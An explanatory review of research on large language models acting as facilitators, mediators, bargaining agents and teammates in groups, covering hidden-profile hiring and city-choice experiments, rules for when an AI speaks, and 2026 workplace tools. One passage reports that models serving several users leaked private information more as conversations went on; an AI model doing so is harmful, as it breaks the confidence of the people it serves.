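# AI in group decisions, negotiation and creative teamwork: how it changes what groups do and achieve

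## What AI does in groups, and why groups need help

Committees, project teams, juries and parties to a dispute all have to turn what several people know and want into a single result. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now used in this work, mostly in the form of large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can read a conversation and write replies. Some guide discussions, while others help people settle disputes, negotiate for one side, or contribute ideas and text.

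For example, three strangers met in a text chat to choose one of three candidates for a professor's post. Each had a sheet of ratings, including some that nobody else had. One candidate was the best on the full set of ratings, but the group could find that out only by combining their sheets. An LLM named quori followed the chat but had no copy of the ratings. When the discussion jumped between many qualities, quori posted a summary of the ratings people had mentioned so far. If one member stayed quiet, it asked that person by name to add something, and if everyone agreed quickly, it argued for a rival candidate.

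Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, ran this task with 138 groups. Of the 46 groups without AI, 15 (32.6%) voted unanimously for the best candidate. Of the 46 that shared one quori, 26 (56.5%) did. In the other 46, each member had a private quori whose messages nobody else saw, and 26 of these groups also succeeded. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.022 for each version), but its size is uncertain. Quori may have multiplied the odds of success by as little as 1.15 or as much as 6.28.

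### Four roles

Quori was a facilitator, meaning a person or AI that guides how a group discusses but has no vote in the decision. A facilitator serves the whole group through procedural steps such as summarising, inviting someone to speak, asking for reasons or keeping time. Guiding the discussion is harder to separate from influencing the decision than it seems, because a message that argues for a rival candidate has to name one and give reasons.

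Two business partners who are splitting up need a different kind of help. They already know they disagree, and each may hold back facts the other could exploit. A mediator is a neutral third party, human or AI, that helps people in a dispute reach their own agreement. It may hear each side in confidence, reword an angry message or suggest terms. It owes both partners the same care and cannot impose a settlement.

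A bargaining agent negotiates for one party and tries to serve that party's interests, as when a shop owner lets an AI haggle with a supplier over price and delivery. The agent may make offers and concessions within limits the owner has set. If the supplier also uses an agent, the two programs can close a deal without either person writing a message.

An AI teammate contributes directly to the group's work, for example by proposing ideas or editing a shared text. Of the four roles, this one gives the AI the most freedom. Because its output becomes part of what the team makes, it is hard to tell afterwards who did what.

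The same model can fill any of these roles, depending on its instructions, who can see its messages and what it is allowed to do.

All four differ from the ordinary chatbot, which advises one person and leaves that person to decide whether to bring the advice into the meeting. Its designers can assume that the person typing is the one to satisfy, and this assumption is built into the software. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) explains that standard chat templates put all human input under a single "user" role, and that training then optimises the model's response to that user.

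An AI that serves a group must decide whose request to follow when two conflict, and whether it may repeat to one member what another told it privately. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) treats these choices as a decision problem with several principals, meaning people whose instructions and interests the system must serve, and who may differ in authority. In tests of leading models from early 2026, the models often failed to keep their priorities stable when users' objectives conflicted, and they violated privacy more often as conversations went on.

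Whether a system sends its messages privately or publicly does not determine which kind of system it is. The private quori wrote to one person at a time, as a chatbot does, but it followed the whole group's chat and its purpose was to improve the group's decision.

### Where groups go wrong

Groups often decide no better than their individual members would, even though a group knows more than any one of them. Psychologists have studied why for decades.

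One problem is that members repeat what everyone already knows. Three doctors might discuss the fever on a patient's chart, while the one who heard about the patient's trip abroad never mentions it. This can happen even when nobody is hiding anything. If each doctor has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact, a fact that all three know will come up about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), and a fact that only one knows will come up just 30% of the time. Garold Stasser and William Titus demonstrated the pattern in 1985 using what is now called a hidden profile, a test task in which members can identify the best option only by pooling their private information. Quori's hiring task was a hidden profile. Córdova and colleagues also point to the 9/11 Commission, which found that American agencies had each held clues to the plot but that none had put them together. That case is harder than the doctors'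 because the agencies worked in a culture that restricted sharing, so a timely summary in a chat window would not have solved the problem.

A few people also tend to dominate group discussions. In an hour-long budget meeting of eight people, for example, two managers might talk for forty minutes while the person who runs the warehouse says nothing. Fairness aside, the group misses whatever the quiet members know.

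Groups can agree before they have properly compared their options. For example, the chair of a hiring panel says "I liked the second one", two others nod, and nobody compares the second candidate with the fourth. Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found in 2010 that people who learn one another's preferences at the start pay less attention to the information that follows. An early show of hands can therefore harm the decision even when everyone is open to persuasion.

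Negotiators miss trades that would help both sides. A buyer who badly needs early delivery and a seller who badly needs quick payment split the difference on both dates, when each could have had the date that mattered more to them. Usually this happens because negotiators believe that whatever one side gains, the other must lose. They miss what researchers call joint gains, the extra total value that parties get by trading concessions on issues they value differently.

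Brainstorming has a poor record too. While one designer explains a folding bicycle, four colleagues wait their turn and forget their own ideas, and the next three suggestions are also for folding designs. In 1958, Donald Taylor, Paul Berry and Clifford Block at Yale found that four people brainstorming together produced fewer different ideas than four people who worked alone and pooled their lists. In 1987, Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe traced most of this loss to people having to wait their turn to speak.

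A trained facilitator can counter much of this, but few groups get one. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, note that five-minute stand-up meetings and quick committee votes rarely have a human facilitator because the cost would be out of proportion to the meeting. They and Córdova's team therefore compared an AI facilitator with no facilitator. Having none is the realistic alternative for most meetings, but the comparison leaves open how the AI would fare against a skilled professional.

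### From terminals in a meeting room to LLMs

Attempts to fix these weaknesses with computers go back to the group decision support systems of the 1980s. Researchers at the University of Arizona built meeting rooms in which every participant sat at a networked computer. People typed ideas anonymously and at the same time, then sorted them and voted. Typing at the same time meant nobody had to wait for a turn, and anonymity made it harder for the boss to dominate.

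Gerardine DeSanctis and Brent Gallupe published the field's best-known framework in 1987. The simplest systems removed obstacles to communication, with shared screens, anonymous entry and vote counting. More advanced ones added formal methods for modelling a decision. At the most ambitious level, the software would shape who communicated with whom and when, and might advise the group on which rules to follow. This description fits an AI facilitator fairly well, but computers at the time could not understand what people meant. They could hide names or enforce a speaking order, and a human facilitator usually ran the session.

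Negotiation software had the same limit. Inspire, a web system from the mid-1990s, let two parties bargain online and, after they reached a deal, searched for another that both would prefer. For this search, each party had to enter its priorities by hand as numbers. Later chatbots could join a group chat, but many acted on a fixed schedule or on simple cues such as how many messages each person had posted.

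LLMs removed much of that limit because they can process ordinary conversation. A model can detect that two people are discussing the same candidate in different words, or that a silent member has yet to mention teaching. Parisi's team also credit recent gains in response time and conversational ability with making live facilitation practical to test at scale. Earlier work tended to focus on summaries after the event and asynchronous exchanges.

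### Shared assistants at work in 2026

When Microsoft announced a set of agents for group work in September 2025, it conceded in a company blog that AI had until then "largely been a personal assistant" (quoted in McCann, 2025, *From Assistant to Facilitator*). The large AI and office software companies tried to change that over the following year.

Claude Tag, which Anthropic released in June 2026, adds its model Claude to channels in the workplace messaging service Slack. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), everyone in a channel shares one Claude, so anyone there can see what it is working on and take over where a colleague left off. Fortune (2026) contrasted this with Slackbot, which was then a private assistant for individual users. Since August, Claude has been able to use the context of the whole channel to decide whether to reply, start a task or stay silent.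 Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) gives an invented example of a small hidden profile. One engineer has a theory about a bug, another has the evidence, neither has time to check, and Claude connects the two messages. Real groups can also fail to combine information that their members hold separately.

Other companies have taken similar steps. An organisation can install a shared @ChatGPT in Slack or Microsoft Teams. Everyone in a shared conversation can see its replies, but users' personal memories and chat history do not automatically carry over, according to OpenAI's *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams*. Microsoft's Facilitator works in Teams meetings, and an update scheduled for late 2026 will let it answer a factual question in the meeting chat if no participant responds (Microsoft, 2026). *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* (Nuñez,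 2026) describes Slack Code, which puts coding agents from several companies into channels where a whole team can watch and redirect them. ChatGPT Space lets people and AI edit the same documents, according to *ChatGPT’s new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs* (Keverenge, 2026).

OpenAI began piloting group conversations with ChatGPT in November 2025. It stopped new ones in July 2026 to simplify the product, according to its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*.

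Most of these tools are teammates in the sense used here, since they write code, draft documents and look things up. Even Microsoft's Facilitator does more than facilitate when it answers a factual question, because it then adds content to the discussion. The companies' own figures measure the assistant more than the team. Anthropic reports that Claude became roughly 30% better at judging when to respond unprompted. That should make it less annoying in a channel, but the figure doesn't measure whether the people there make better decisions or build better things.

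### Benefit to each user and benefit to the group

The central problem is that AI can provide one of those two benefits without the other. In the larger of two studies by Parisi and colleagues, 675 people in groups of three divided a charity budget, with and without an AI facilitator. They clearly preferred having one, but it did not significantly increase their agreement, which was high to begin with and left little room for improvement. In the hiring experiment, people scored the shared quori above the private one on seven of eight survey items, although each version led 26 of 46 groups to the right candidate. In creative work, one benefit can even grow while the other shrinks. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), concludes that AI improves individual creative performance and reduces collective diversity, the degree to which the outputs of many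 people or teams differ. A bargaining agent can likewise win its owner a better price purely at the other side's expense. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in a remark reproduced by Willison (2026) that staff there dislike it when a coworker's ChatGPT contacts them for help, even with work they would gladly do if the coworker asked. This is one executive's impression rather than a measurement, but it describes a tool that saves time for its user and annoys a colleague.

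## How an AI facilitator decides when to speak and to whom

An ordinary chatbot replies to every message from its user. In a group chat, people write mostly to each other, so a facilitator that replied to every message would disrupt the conversation. But if it spoke only when asked, it would overlook quiet members who never ask for help.

An AI facilitator can't decide when to speak just by imitating human turn-taking, because the words alone rarely settle whose turn it is. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, gave language models the last five messages of real group chats and asked who would write next. GPT-4o was right 69.7% of the time when the latest message addressed a particular person, but 12.1% of the time when anyone could reply, about the same as random guessing (12.7%). Anyone could reply to 95% of the messages in those chats.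 Designers therefore have to write a rule for when a message from the AI would be useful.

### The loop behind quori

Quori, the facilitator in Córdova and colleagues' hiring experiment, uses two calls to GPT-5. The first, the evaluator, judges whether the group needs help, and the second, the generator, writes the message.

Every ten seconds the software checks whether anyone has posted. If so, the evaluator reads the latest part of the chat and scores each of quori's three interventions from 0 to 100 for how much it would help at that moment. The interventions are the summary, the nudge to a quiet member and the devil's advocate message against an early consensus. The evaluator's instructions define 80–100 as a strong need, 60–70 as moderate, 40–50 as neutral and 10–30 as counterproductive.

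The instructions also list cues for setting each score. The summary score should go up when people discuss several things in parallel or ask what they have covered. The nudge score should go up when one or two people dominate, or when someone has written nothing in the last eight to ten lines. The devil's advocate score should go up when people agree quickly without objections. Each score should fall if quori took that action within about the last five messages, and all three should stay low at the start of a discussion.

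The software acts only on the highest score, and only if it exceeds 70. The generator then writes a message of fewer than 75 words. If a participant posts while the model is working, the software discards the draft and starts again from the updated chat.

```
every 10 seconds:
    if no participant has posted since the last check:
        wait for the next check

    repeat:
        chat   = latest messages
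        scores = evaluate(chat)     # summary, nudge, devil's advocate
        best   = intervention with the highest score

        if scores[best] <= 70:
            send nothing; wait for the next check

        draft = generate(best, chat)

        if no participant has posted in the meantime:
            send draft; wait for the next check

        # otherwise discard the draft and repeat
```

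Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are choosing between a hotel, a college and a museum for a conference. The scores here are invented but are based on the cues above.

| Time | New in the chat | Summary | Nudge | Devil's advocate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:30 | Ana and Ben have each named a favourite | 15 | 20 | 15 | No message |
| 2:00 | Ana and Ben have compared prices, parking and catering; Chloe has written nothing | 65 | 90 | 30 | Quori drafts a nudge to Chloe, but she posts first, so the draft goes |
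| 2:20 | Chloe has warned that the college has no lift, and Ben has asked what they have covered | 85 | 20 | 30 | Quori posts a summary |
| 3:10 | All three have quickly agreed on the museum | 25 | 20 | 85 | Quori makes a case for the hotel |

The final check stopped quori from reminding Chloe to speak just after she had spoken. However, the same check could keep quori quiet when the group needs it. The typical gap between messages in the experiment was 14 seconds, and both calls to GPT-5 had to finish before the next message arrived. People who are agreeing quickly probably also type quickly, so objections to a hasty consensus are the drafts most likely to arrive too late. Even so, 76% of participants with the shared quori saw at least one devil's advocate message.

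Quori also had help that a facilitator in an ordinary meeting would lack. The instructions for the shared version listed which member held which kind of information, for example that one member had the ratings for mentorship and teaching.

### Other ways to pick the moment

The simplest trigger is a fixed time interval. In *How Should the Agent Communicate to the Group?*, Do, Kong and colleagues (2022) built a bot that counted each member's messages and distinct words every six minutes, then singled out whoever was lowest on either count. This kept the number of interventions equal across the versions they wanted to compare, but it also meant that the bot singled someone out even when the group was well balanced.

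*Diplomat* (2021), a framework for building rule-based chat facilitators, separates timed messages like these from messages that respond to a participant's behavior, such as talking too much. Quori checks the chat on a timer but evaluates it only after a new message, so a group that stops typing gets no help until someone posts again.

*Multi-User Chat Assistant (MUCA)* (Mao, Ting and colleagues, 2024) describes an early LLM system that chose among seven ranked strategies. Each strategy had a trigger condition, and MUCA used the highest-ranked one whose condition was met. By default, answering a direct request ranked first, followed by summarising, encouraging a quiet member and moving to a new topic. *GroupGPT* (2026) credits MUCA with first setting out the three choices a group chatbot faces: what to say, when to respond and whom to answer.

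MUCA classed a member as quiet only if they had sent far fewer and far shorter messages than average over a long stretch of chat and had also written very little recently. Someone who went silent for a minute to read a document would not qualify. A ranked list like MUCA's is easy to predict and adjust, but it cannot weigh a strong need for one intervention against a slight need for another, as quori's scores can.

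Other designs use the expensive model only when the mediator needs to speak. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested a dispute mediator in which the small, fast GPT-5-mini rates the need to intervene from 1 to 10 after each message. If the score is above 7, the larger GPT-5 writes a reply. The reasons to intervene include personal attacks, deadlock, misunderstanding, impossible demands and a direct request for help. Because the two parties must take turns, neither can post while the mediator is composing, so the system does not need quori's final check. The mediator spoke often, an average of 7.1 times per dispute.

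The system in *ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for eight kinds of breakdown in teamwork: conflict, uncertainty, a vague plan, a forgotten constraint, drift from the goal, repetitive discussion, unbalanced participation and a risky commitment. It does not speak every time it finds one. If one person has forgotten the budget limit and a colleague is already correcting them, the AI should stay silent. If nobody has noticed, it selects a set of instructions for that kind of problem and writes the group a short reminder.

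The test of ProACT used 3,244 points in real and synthetic conversations, half labeled as moments to stay silent and half as moments to send a message. At the points labeled for silence, a plain GPT-5.4 chatbot replied every time, while the same model with ProACT still replied 39.3% of the time.

It is also unclear how far to trust those marks. Language models assigned most of them, and people reviewed the doubtful cases. A separate AI judge found only 34.8% of the plain chatbot's replies at the "silent" points inappropriate, so it disagreed with the marks in most of those cases. The conversations had also already happened, so nobody in them could respond to the AI or be annoyed by it.

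Liu and colleagues' system models an AI's motivation to speak. After each new message, or ten seconds without one, an LLM generates several short, hidden remarks, which the designers call inner thoughts. It then lists reasons for and against making each remark and rates the motivation from 1 to 5. The criteria come from 24 people who reviewed their own group chats and explained why they had spoken or held back. They mentioned relevance most often, but also filling gaps in what others knew, correcting urgent mistakes and leaving room for others to speak.

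The score combines the rating with how long the AI has been silent:

score = (1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄ + 5·p₅) × 1.02ᵏ

Here p₁ to p₅ are the probabilities that the model assigns to ratings of 1 to 5, and k is the number of steps since the AI last spoke. If the model assigns 60% to a rating of 4 and 40% to a rating of 3, the score starts at 3.6 and rises to about 4.4 after the AI has been silent for ten steps. When anyone may speak, the AI makes its best remark if the score reaches a set threshold. If someone has just asked another person a question, the AI interrupts only if the score reaches a separate threshold.

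This makes sense for an AI that takes part in the conversation, since people who have been quiet for a while often want to say something. It fits a facilitator less well, because a group that is working well may need nothing from its facilitator for a long time. The remark in the example is no more useful at 4.4 than it was at 3.6.

### Public or private messages

In their 2022 experiment, Do and colleagues had 185 people in 42 groups write a slogan for a bake sale. A bot either named the quietest member or addressed everyone, either in public or in private. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly people contributed. It is 0 when everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 when one person does everything.

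Naming the quiet member in public produced the least balanced discussions, with a coefficient of 0.19, compared with 0.11 for naming that person privately and 0.10 for a public message to everyone. With only seven groups per version, these figures are uncertain, but the participants' comments help explain the pattern. Twenty people said being named in public embarrassed people or made them withdraw. Private messages avoided this, although 12 people said the messages were easy to ignore.

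In another version, the bot privately asked the most active member to bring the quiet one into the conversation. People rated this less embarrassing than naming the quiet member publicly (2.93 versus 3.91 on a seven-point scale).

Participants in the hiring experiment, by contrast, preferred the shared quori, probably because its messages had different content. The 2022 bot told people that they had contributed little, which most would rather hear in private. Quori mainly sent summaries, which are more useful when everyone can see the same one. One participant with a private quori wished that its messages were "universal info between all participants", and another disliked that it gave each member different responses. It might therefore make sense for a facilitator to nudge people in private and share summaries with the whole group, but neither experiment tested that combination.

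In a face-to-face meeting, an AI needs extra hardware to communicate privately with one person. *ChatMuse* (2026) displays suggestions in one person's mixed-reality headset, which overlays text on the wearer's view of the room. The AI can then make suggestions without talking over anyone, but the system must record the speech and track the head movements of everyone in the group, including those it is not helping.

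### What a bad threshold costs

If the threshold is too low, the AI interrupts, which participants complained about in the charity study by Parisi and colleagues. Its messages can also displace human talk, though the hiring experiment showed no sign of this, since groups with quori sent no fewer messages than the others. But they had to read quori's messages during discussions that typically lasted less than eight minutes. People wrote about 26 messages per group, averaging eight words each, or some 210 words in all. Three quori messages at its upper limit would have been longer than that.

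If the threshold for speaking is too high, the AI stays silent when the group needs it, and people may not notice. *To Err is AI* (Do, Kong and colleagues, 2023) compared this error with unneeded prompting in a study of 175 people. One version of the bot told every member that they were contributing too little. Another flagged nobody, although each group included a scripted member who sent only two short messages.

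When the errors went uncorrected, the bot that raised false alarms scored 2.69 out of 7 for acceptance, which included people's willingness to use it. The bot that missed the quiet member scored 4.96. But the false alarms also led people to contribute more, with a participation score, weighted by message quality, of 110 versus 80. Do and colleagues recommend avoiding false alarms when acceptance matters most, and tolerating more of them when the priority is balanced participation.

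A company that adjusted its facilitator using only user ratings would tend to make it too quiet, because people resent an unfair reminder but have little reason to rate a bot lower for a message it never sent.

Casual conversation may be an exception, because people notice there when the AI isn't joining in. Liu and colleagues had 12 people, in pairs, chat about hobbies and travel with three versions of their bot. Six liked the moderately active version best, four the most talkative and two the most selective. Seven rated the most selective version worst. A committee trying to finish its agenda may want a less talkative AI than people chatting about a holiday do.

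### Where the thresholds come from

Few of these rules rest on evidence that they pick the right moment.

| Source | Rule for speaking | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Córdova and colleagues | Score above 70 out of 100 | The scale in the prompt, plus pilot chats |
| Hale and Gratch | Score above 7 out of 10 | Comparison of several thresholds on recorded disputes |
| Liu and colleagues | Score of at least 3.59 (moderately active) or 4.09 (selective) out of 5 | Trial and error |
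| Yang and colleagues | Yes-or-no diagnosis | Tests on labelled conversations |
| Mao and colleagues | Ranked rules with trigger conditions | The designers' judgement |

The mediator's threshold has the best support of the three numerical ones. In an earlier study of recorded disputes, a threshold of 7 led the model to intervene more often in disputes that ended in deadlock. The threshold therefore picks out disputes in trouble, but recordings cannot show whether intervening would have helped. In their live experiment, Hale and Gratch also had GPT-5-mini mark where it would have spoken in disputes that had no mediator, so they could compare what followed similar moments with and without a message. This comparison tests whether speaking at the chosen moments helps, but not whether other moments would have been better.

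Nobody in these studies compared the quality of decisions made by live groups at different thresholds. A direct test would set quori's threshold to 50, 70 and 90 in different groups and count how many chose the right candidate. Córdova and colleagues, who used only 70, call for a more "empirically validated design" for deciding when to intervene. Designers might have to repeat the test whenever they changed the model, because another model could score the same conversation differently.

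## Drawing out information that only some members hold

A panel of three is choosing between candidates A, B and C, and its members agree that the candidate with the most strengths should get the job. All three know the same single strength of each candidate. Each member also knows strengths that the others don't: member 1 knows two of A's, member 2 knows one of A's and two of B's, and member 3 knows one of A's and two of C's.

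| | A | B | C | Favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths member 1 knows | 3 | 1 | 1 | A |
| Strengths member 2 knows | 2 | 3 | 1 | B |
| Strengths member 3 knows | 2 | 1 | 3 | C |
| Strengths the panel knows in total | 5 | 3 | 3 | A |

This is a small hidden profile. Everyone has counted correctly and prefers a different candidate, yet A leads 5 to 3 to 3 once the members combine what they know.

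Talking may not be enough to reveal this. Suppose each member argues for their favourite by naming the strengths that the others don't know about. With the public strengths included, the panel has heard three strengths each for A, B and C. An AI that summarised the chat accurately could still report a tie. Members 2 and 3 each know one more strength of A, but neither had reason to mention it while arguing for someone else. Member 2 could now work out that A leads B by four to three, but only by counting a fact against their own favourite.

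A facilitator can therefore fail because members never mention what only they know, or because the group gives that information too little weight when they do.

### Early nudges

Automated prompts that encourage people to contribute have a mixed record. In *Using Digital Nudges to Enhance Collective Intelligence in Online Collaboration*, Gupta, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested four prompts on nearly 170 temporary online groups of three or four people. According to a summary from the Tepper School of Business at Carnegie Mellon University, only the prompt asking members to discuss their skills and how to apply them to the task improved the groups' ability to work together.

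Asking members to agree on how to divide the work had no effect, and a checklist for assigning and tracking tasks led to a weaker strategy. A live display of each member's effort reduced the group's total effort, possibly because the hardest workers saw that they could do less.

Of the four prompts, the one that helped is the closest to what a hidden profile requires, since it encouraged people to find out what each of them could add. In later experiments at Carnegie Mellon University, however, live feedback on effort, use of skills and coordination changed how teams of four behaved in an online search-and-rescue task but did not improve their performance.

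### More facts without better decisions

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) studied 1,475 people in 281 groups to test whether an LLM facilitator could do better than such prompts.

Each group's five decision makers had ten minutes of text chat to choose which of three invented cities should host a large sporting event. There were ten facts about each city. With good facts counted as +1, bad facts as −1 and neutral facts as 0, Eldoron scores 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each member saw only 14 or 15 of the 30 facts, and Myloria scored highest on all five members' sheets. For example, everyone knew that Eldoron was humid, while only one member knew that its public transport was easy to use. So all five had reason to start with the same wrong favourite, unlike the panel choosing between A, B and C.

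The researchers randomly assigned each group to one of four conditions. Some groups had no help. Before starting, others saw one message saying that people might have different information and that they should encourage everyone to share it. In the third condition, a sixth participant acted as facilitator, and in the fourth, GPT-4o did.

The human and AI facilitators had no facts about the cities. Both had instructions to make sure everyone contributed and to keep track of the pros and cons. GPT-4o wrote to the group every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. The human facilitators were ordinary participants from the same recruitment site, so the experiment does not show how GPT-4o compares with a trained professional.

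| | No help | One message | Human facilitator | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 70 | 71 | 70 | 70 |
| Extra facts mentioned, compared with no help | – | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Groups where every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups where the facts mentioned favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Groups that chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups helped by GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more facts than groups without help, a moderate effect of 0.61 standard deviations. They also mentioned more facts than groups with a message or a human facilitator. Neither the message nor the human facilitator significantly increased the number of facts mentioned compared with no help.

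The increase came from members who would otherwise have added little or nothing. Each group's least active member contributed more new facts with GPT-4o than without it, while the most active member contributed about as many. Groups sent no more messages than usual, so their messages contained more facts on average.

GPT-4o addressed a member by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators, 23% of whom never did so. Its messages were also much longer, averaging 79 words compared with nine.

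None of this improved the decisions. Without help, 22 of 70 groups chose Eldoron, compared with 15 of the 71 that saw the message, 21 of the 70 with a human facilitator and 16 of the 70 with GPT-4o. Chance could easily produce differences this large (p = 0.42). Comparing GPT-4o directly with no help gives a 95% confidence interval from 23 percentage points worse to 6 points better. GPT-4o may have had no effect or even done some harm, but a large benefit on this task is unlikely.

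Missing information was only part of the problem. In 60% of the groups without help, the facts people mentioned already favoured Eldoron, yet only 31% chose it. With GPT-4o the gap was wider, at 63% and 23%. The title of Alan Dennis's 1996 paper, "You can lead a group to information, but you can't make it think", describes the same difficulty.

This may be partly because groups paid more attention to facts about the city they started with. Across all the groups, each extra point for Eldoron multiplied the odds of choosing it over Myloria by about 1.5, while each extra point for Myloria cut those odds by about half. This is what one would expect if people kept deciding based on whether Myloria was good enough, though the pattern doesn't prove what caused their choices.

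Eldoron is the best choice, and the others are wrong, only if every fact counts equally. A group that worried more about humidity than about tourism could reasonably disagree. Alsobay and colleagues treat the scoring as a benchmark for how groups use information, and don't claim that every sensible group should follow it.

Participants rated GPT-4o above the human facilitators for encouraging people to share information and for summarising it, but also found it more distracting. Some welcomed being prompted by name, while one said that it "made me feel a bit pressured". Participants rated the discussions about equally productive in all four conditions.

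### More correct votes in the hiring task

The hiring experiment with quori had a better result. Its task was close to the panel example. Each candidate had ten qualities, rated average, good or exceptional. Candidate A had four exceptional ratings, while B and C had three each. All three members could see four of the qualities, and each member could also see two that the others could not. Again each member's sheet made a different candidate look best, so one member had reason to prefer A from the start.

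Because the lead was narrow, a tempting shortcut could make the group choose the wrong candidate. If each member reports how many exceptional ratings they can see for each candidate and the group adds up the numbers, C wins with seven, ahead of A with six and B with five. C comes out ahead because two of its strengths are on everyone's sheet, so the group counts each of them three times. To avoid this mistake, members have to name the qualities as well as count them.

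Quori's summaries listed ratings by name. After adjusting for how much each group wrote, people using the shared version also sent 35% fewer vague messages, such as a claim that one candidate had the most exceptional ratings. The private version had no significant effect on vague messages.

Córdova and colleagues examined participants' 3,655 messages to find out why both versions of quori raised the success rate from about a third to over half.

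Groups without AI mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six private ratings for A. Those with the private quori mentioned 1.9, and those with the shared quori 2.3. Only the increase with the shared version was statistically significant (p = 0.014), in a one-sided test used because the researchers had predicted an increase. The difference between the two versions could be due to chance (p = 0.084).

The private quori had a clearer effect on repetition. Groups using it repeated public ratings about half as often as groups without AI, once the researchers adjusted for the number of messages and different qualities discussed. The shared version reduced repetition by an estimated 38%, but this was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). The raw number of repetitions did not differ significantly between conditions.

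People felt more like they were collaborating with the shared quori, a difference of 0.56 points on a five-point scale and the largest in the ratings. One participant said it "seemed to understand me more than my teammates did". However, people who had either version rated the quality of their group's discussion and the effort it took about the same as people without AI did.

More sharing explains little of the improvement in decisions. The researchers checked whether A had the most exceptional ratings among those each member had seen, either on their own sheet or in the chat. All three members could see that A was ahead in 15 of the 46 groups without AI, 12 with the private quori and 19 with the shared one. Groups with the private quori therefore had slightly less complete information than groups without AI, but 26 of them succeeded, compared with 15 of the groups without AI.

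Based on the same figures, about 16 or 17 of the groups with the shared quori would have succeeded, instead of 26, if they had used their information only as well as groups without AI did. Some of these comparisons rest on just a few groups, so the estimate could be well off, but it suggests that quori mainly helped people act on what they already knew.

### The effect of reaching agreement

The researchers counted a group as successful only if all three members voted for A. A group with two votes for A and one for B counted as a failure, just like a group that agreed on B. Quori could therefore raise the success rate just by helping the last member switch to A.

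It did make agreement much more common. The odds ratios that Córdova and colleagues report for reaching a unanimous vote imply the following results.

| | No AI | Private quori | Shared quori |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for A | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous for B or C | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split vote | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Unanimous groups that chose A | 65% | 70% | 68% |

Groups that agreed chose almost as well without AI as with it. Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer split votes.

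Even so, quori seems to have done more than hurry people into a decision. With the private version, 14 more groups were unanimous than with no AI, and the number unanimous for A rose by 11. With the shared version, the increases were 15 and 11. If quori had pushed undecided groups towards a candidate at random, only about five of the extra agreements would have been on A. The groups that needed help to agree may also have been the harder cases, and getting those right as often as the others would be an achievement.

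But the improvement might look much smaller under majority voting. Suppose two of the three members backed A in 15 of the 23 split groups without AI, in six of the nine with the private quori and in five of the eight with the shared one. Majority voting would then give 30, 32 and 31 correct decisions out of 46. These majorities are hypothetical but consistent with the reported results.

The benefit therefore depends partly on how a group makes decisions. Having fewer members hold out against the right answer helps a jury that must be unanimous, but it may not change a committee's decision if the majority had already chosen that answer. In the hiring task, each participant earned a $1.50 bonus only if all three chose the best candidate.

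The city experiment left almost no room for this kind of gain. Alsobay and colleagues asked each member separately what the group had decided and took the majority's answer as the group's decision. In 254 of the 281 groups, every member gave the same answer. Agreement was also high in the charity study by Parisi and colleagues. The results of the two hidden-profile experiments may therefore differ partly because the researchers measured success differently.

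### Other explanations for the different results

The members' starting favourites probably mattered too. In every hiring group, one person's sheet favoured A, so that person had a reason to name A's strengths and defend them. In the city groups, nobody's sheet favoured Eldoron, so members could only come to support it during the discussion, after they had all seen a case for Myloria.

Another hidden profile study supports this explanation. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025), 81 student teams each chose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. The information sheets led most people to prefer a weaker candidate before the discussion, but some favoured the best one, Gamma. Of the seven teams that chose Gamma without AI, six had a member who had favoured Gamma from the start. All eight teams that chose Gamma with an AI that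 knew only some of the facts also had such a member.

An early supporter brings a vote as well as arguments, so these figures don't show how much persuasion took place. But they fit a 2006 finding by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues that human groups solved hidden profiles more often when members began with different preferences.

The hiring task also had a clearer rule than the city task. Participants were told that the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings, and had to pass a question about this before continuing. Once a summary listed those ratings, the group mostly had to count them. People choosing a city had to decide for themselves whether pleasant breezes made up for complaints about traffic, and a list of pros and cons helps less with that kind of judgement. They also received the same payment whatever they chose.

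Another possible reason is that Quori could play devil's advocate, arguing for a rival when a group agreed quickly, while GPT-4o had instructions only to draw people out and keep track of what they mentioned. Such a challenge seems particularly suited to five people who all arrive with the same favourite. But a facilitator that hasn't been given the facts can use only what people have already mentioned, so it can't argue for Eldoron's public transport unless someone has brought it up.

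Earlier evidence for an AI devil's advocate is limited. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked 120 groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. A separate AI model gave each group a prediction, and GPT-3.5 then challenged either that prediction or the group's majority view. It did this either once at the start or throughout the discussion.

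Groups became significantly more accurate only when GPT-3.5 challenged the other AI's prediction throughout (p = 0.047). Challenging the majority had no significant effect in either form. The most accurate groups also rated their own performance lowest, perhaps because the constant argument was unpleasant. Some participants lost patience when GPT-3.5 repeated itself, and one suggested leaving it to argue by itself.

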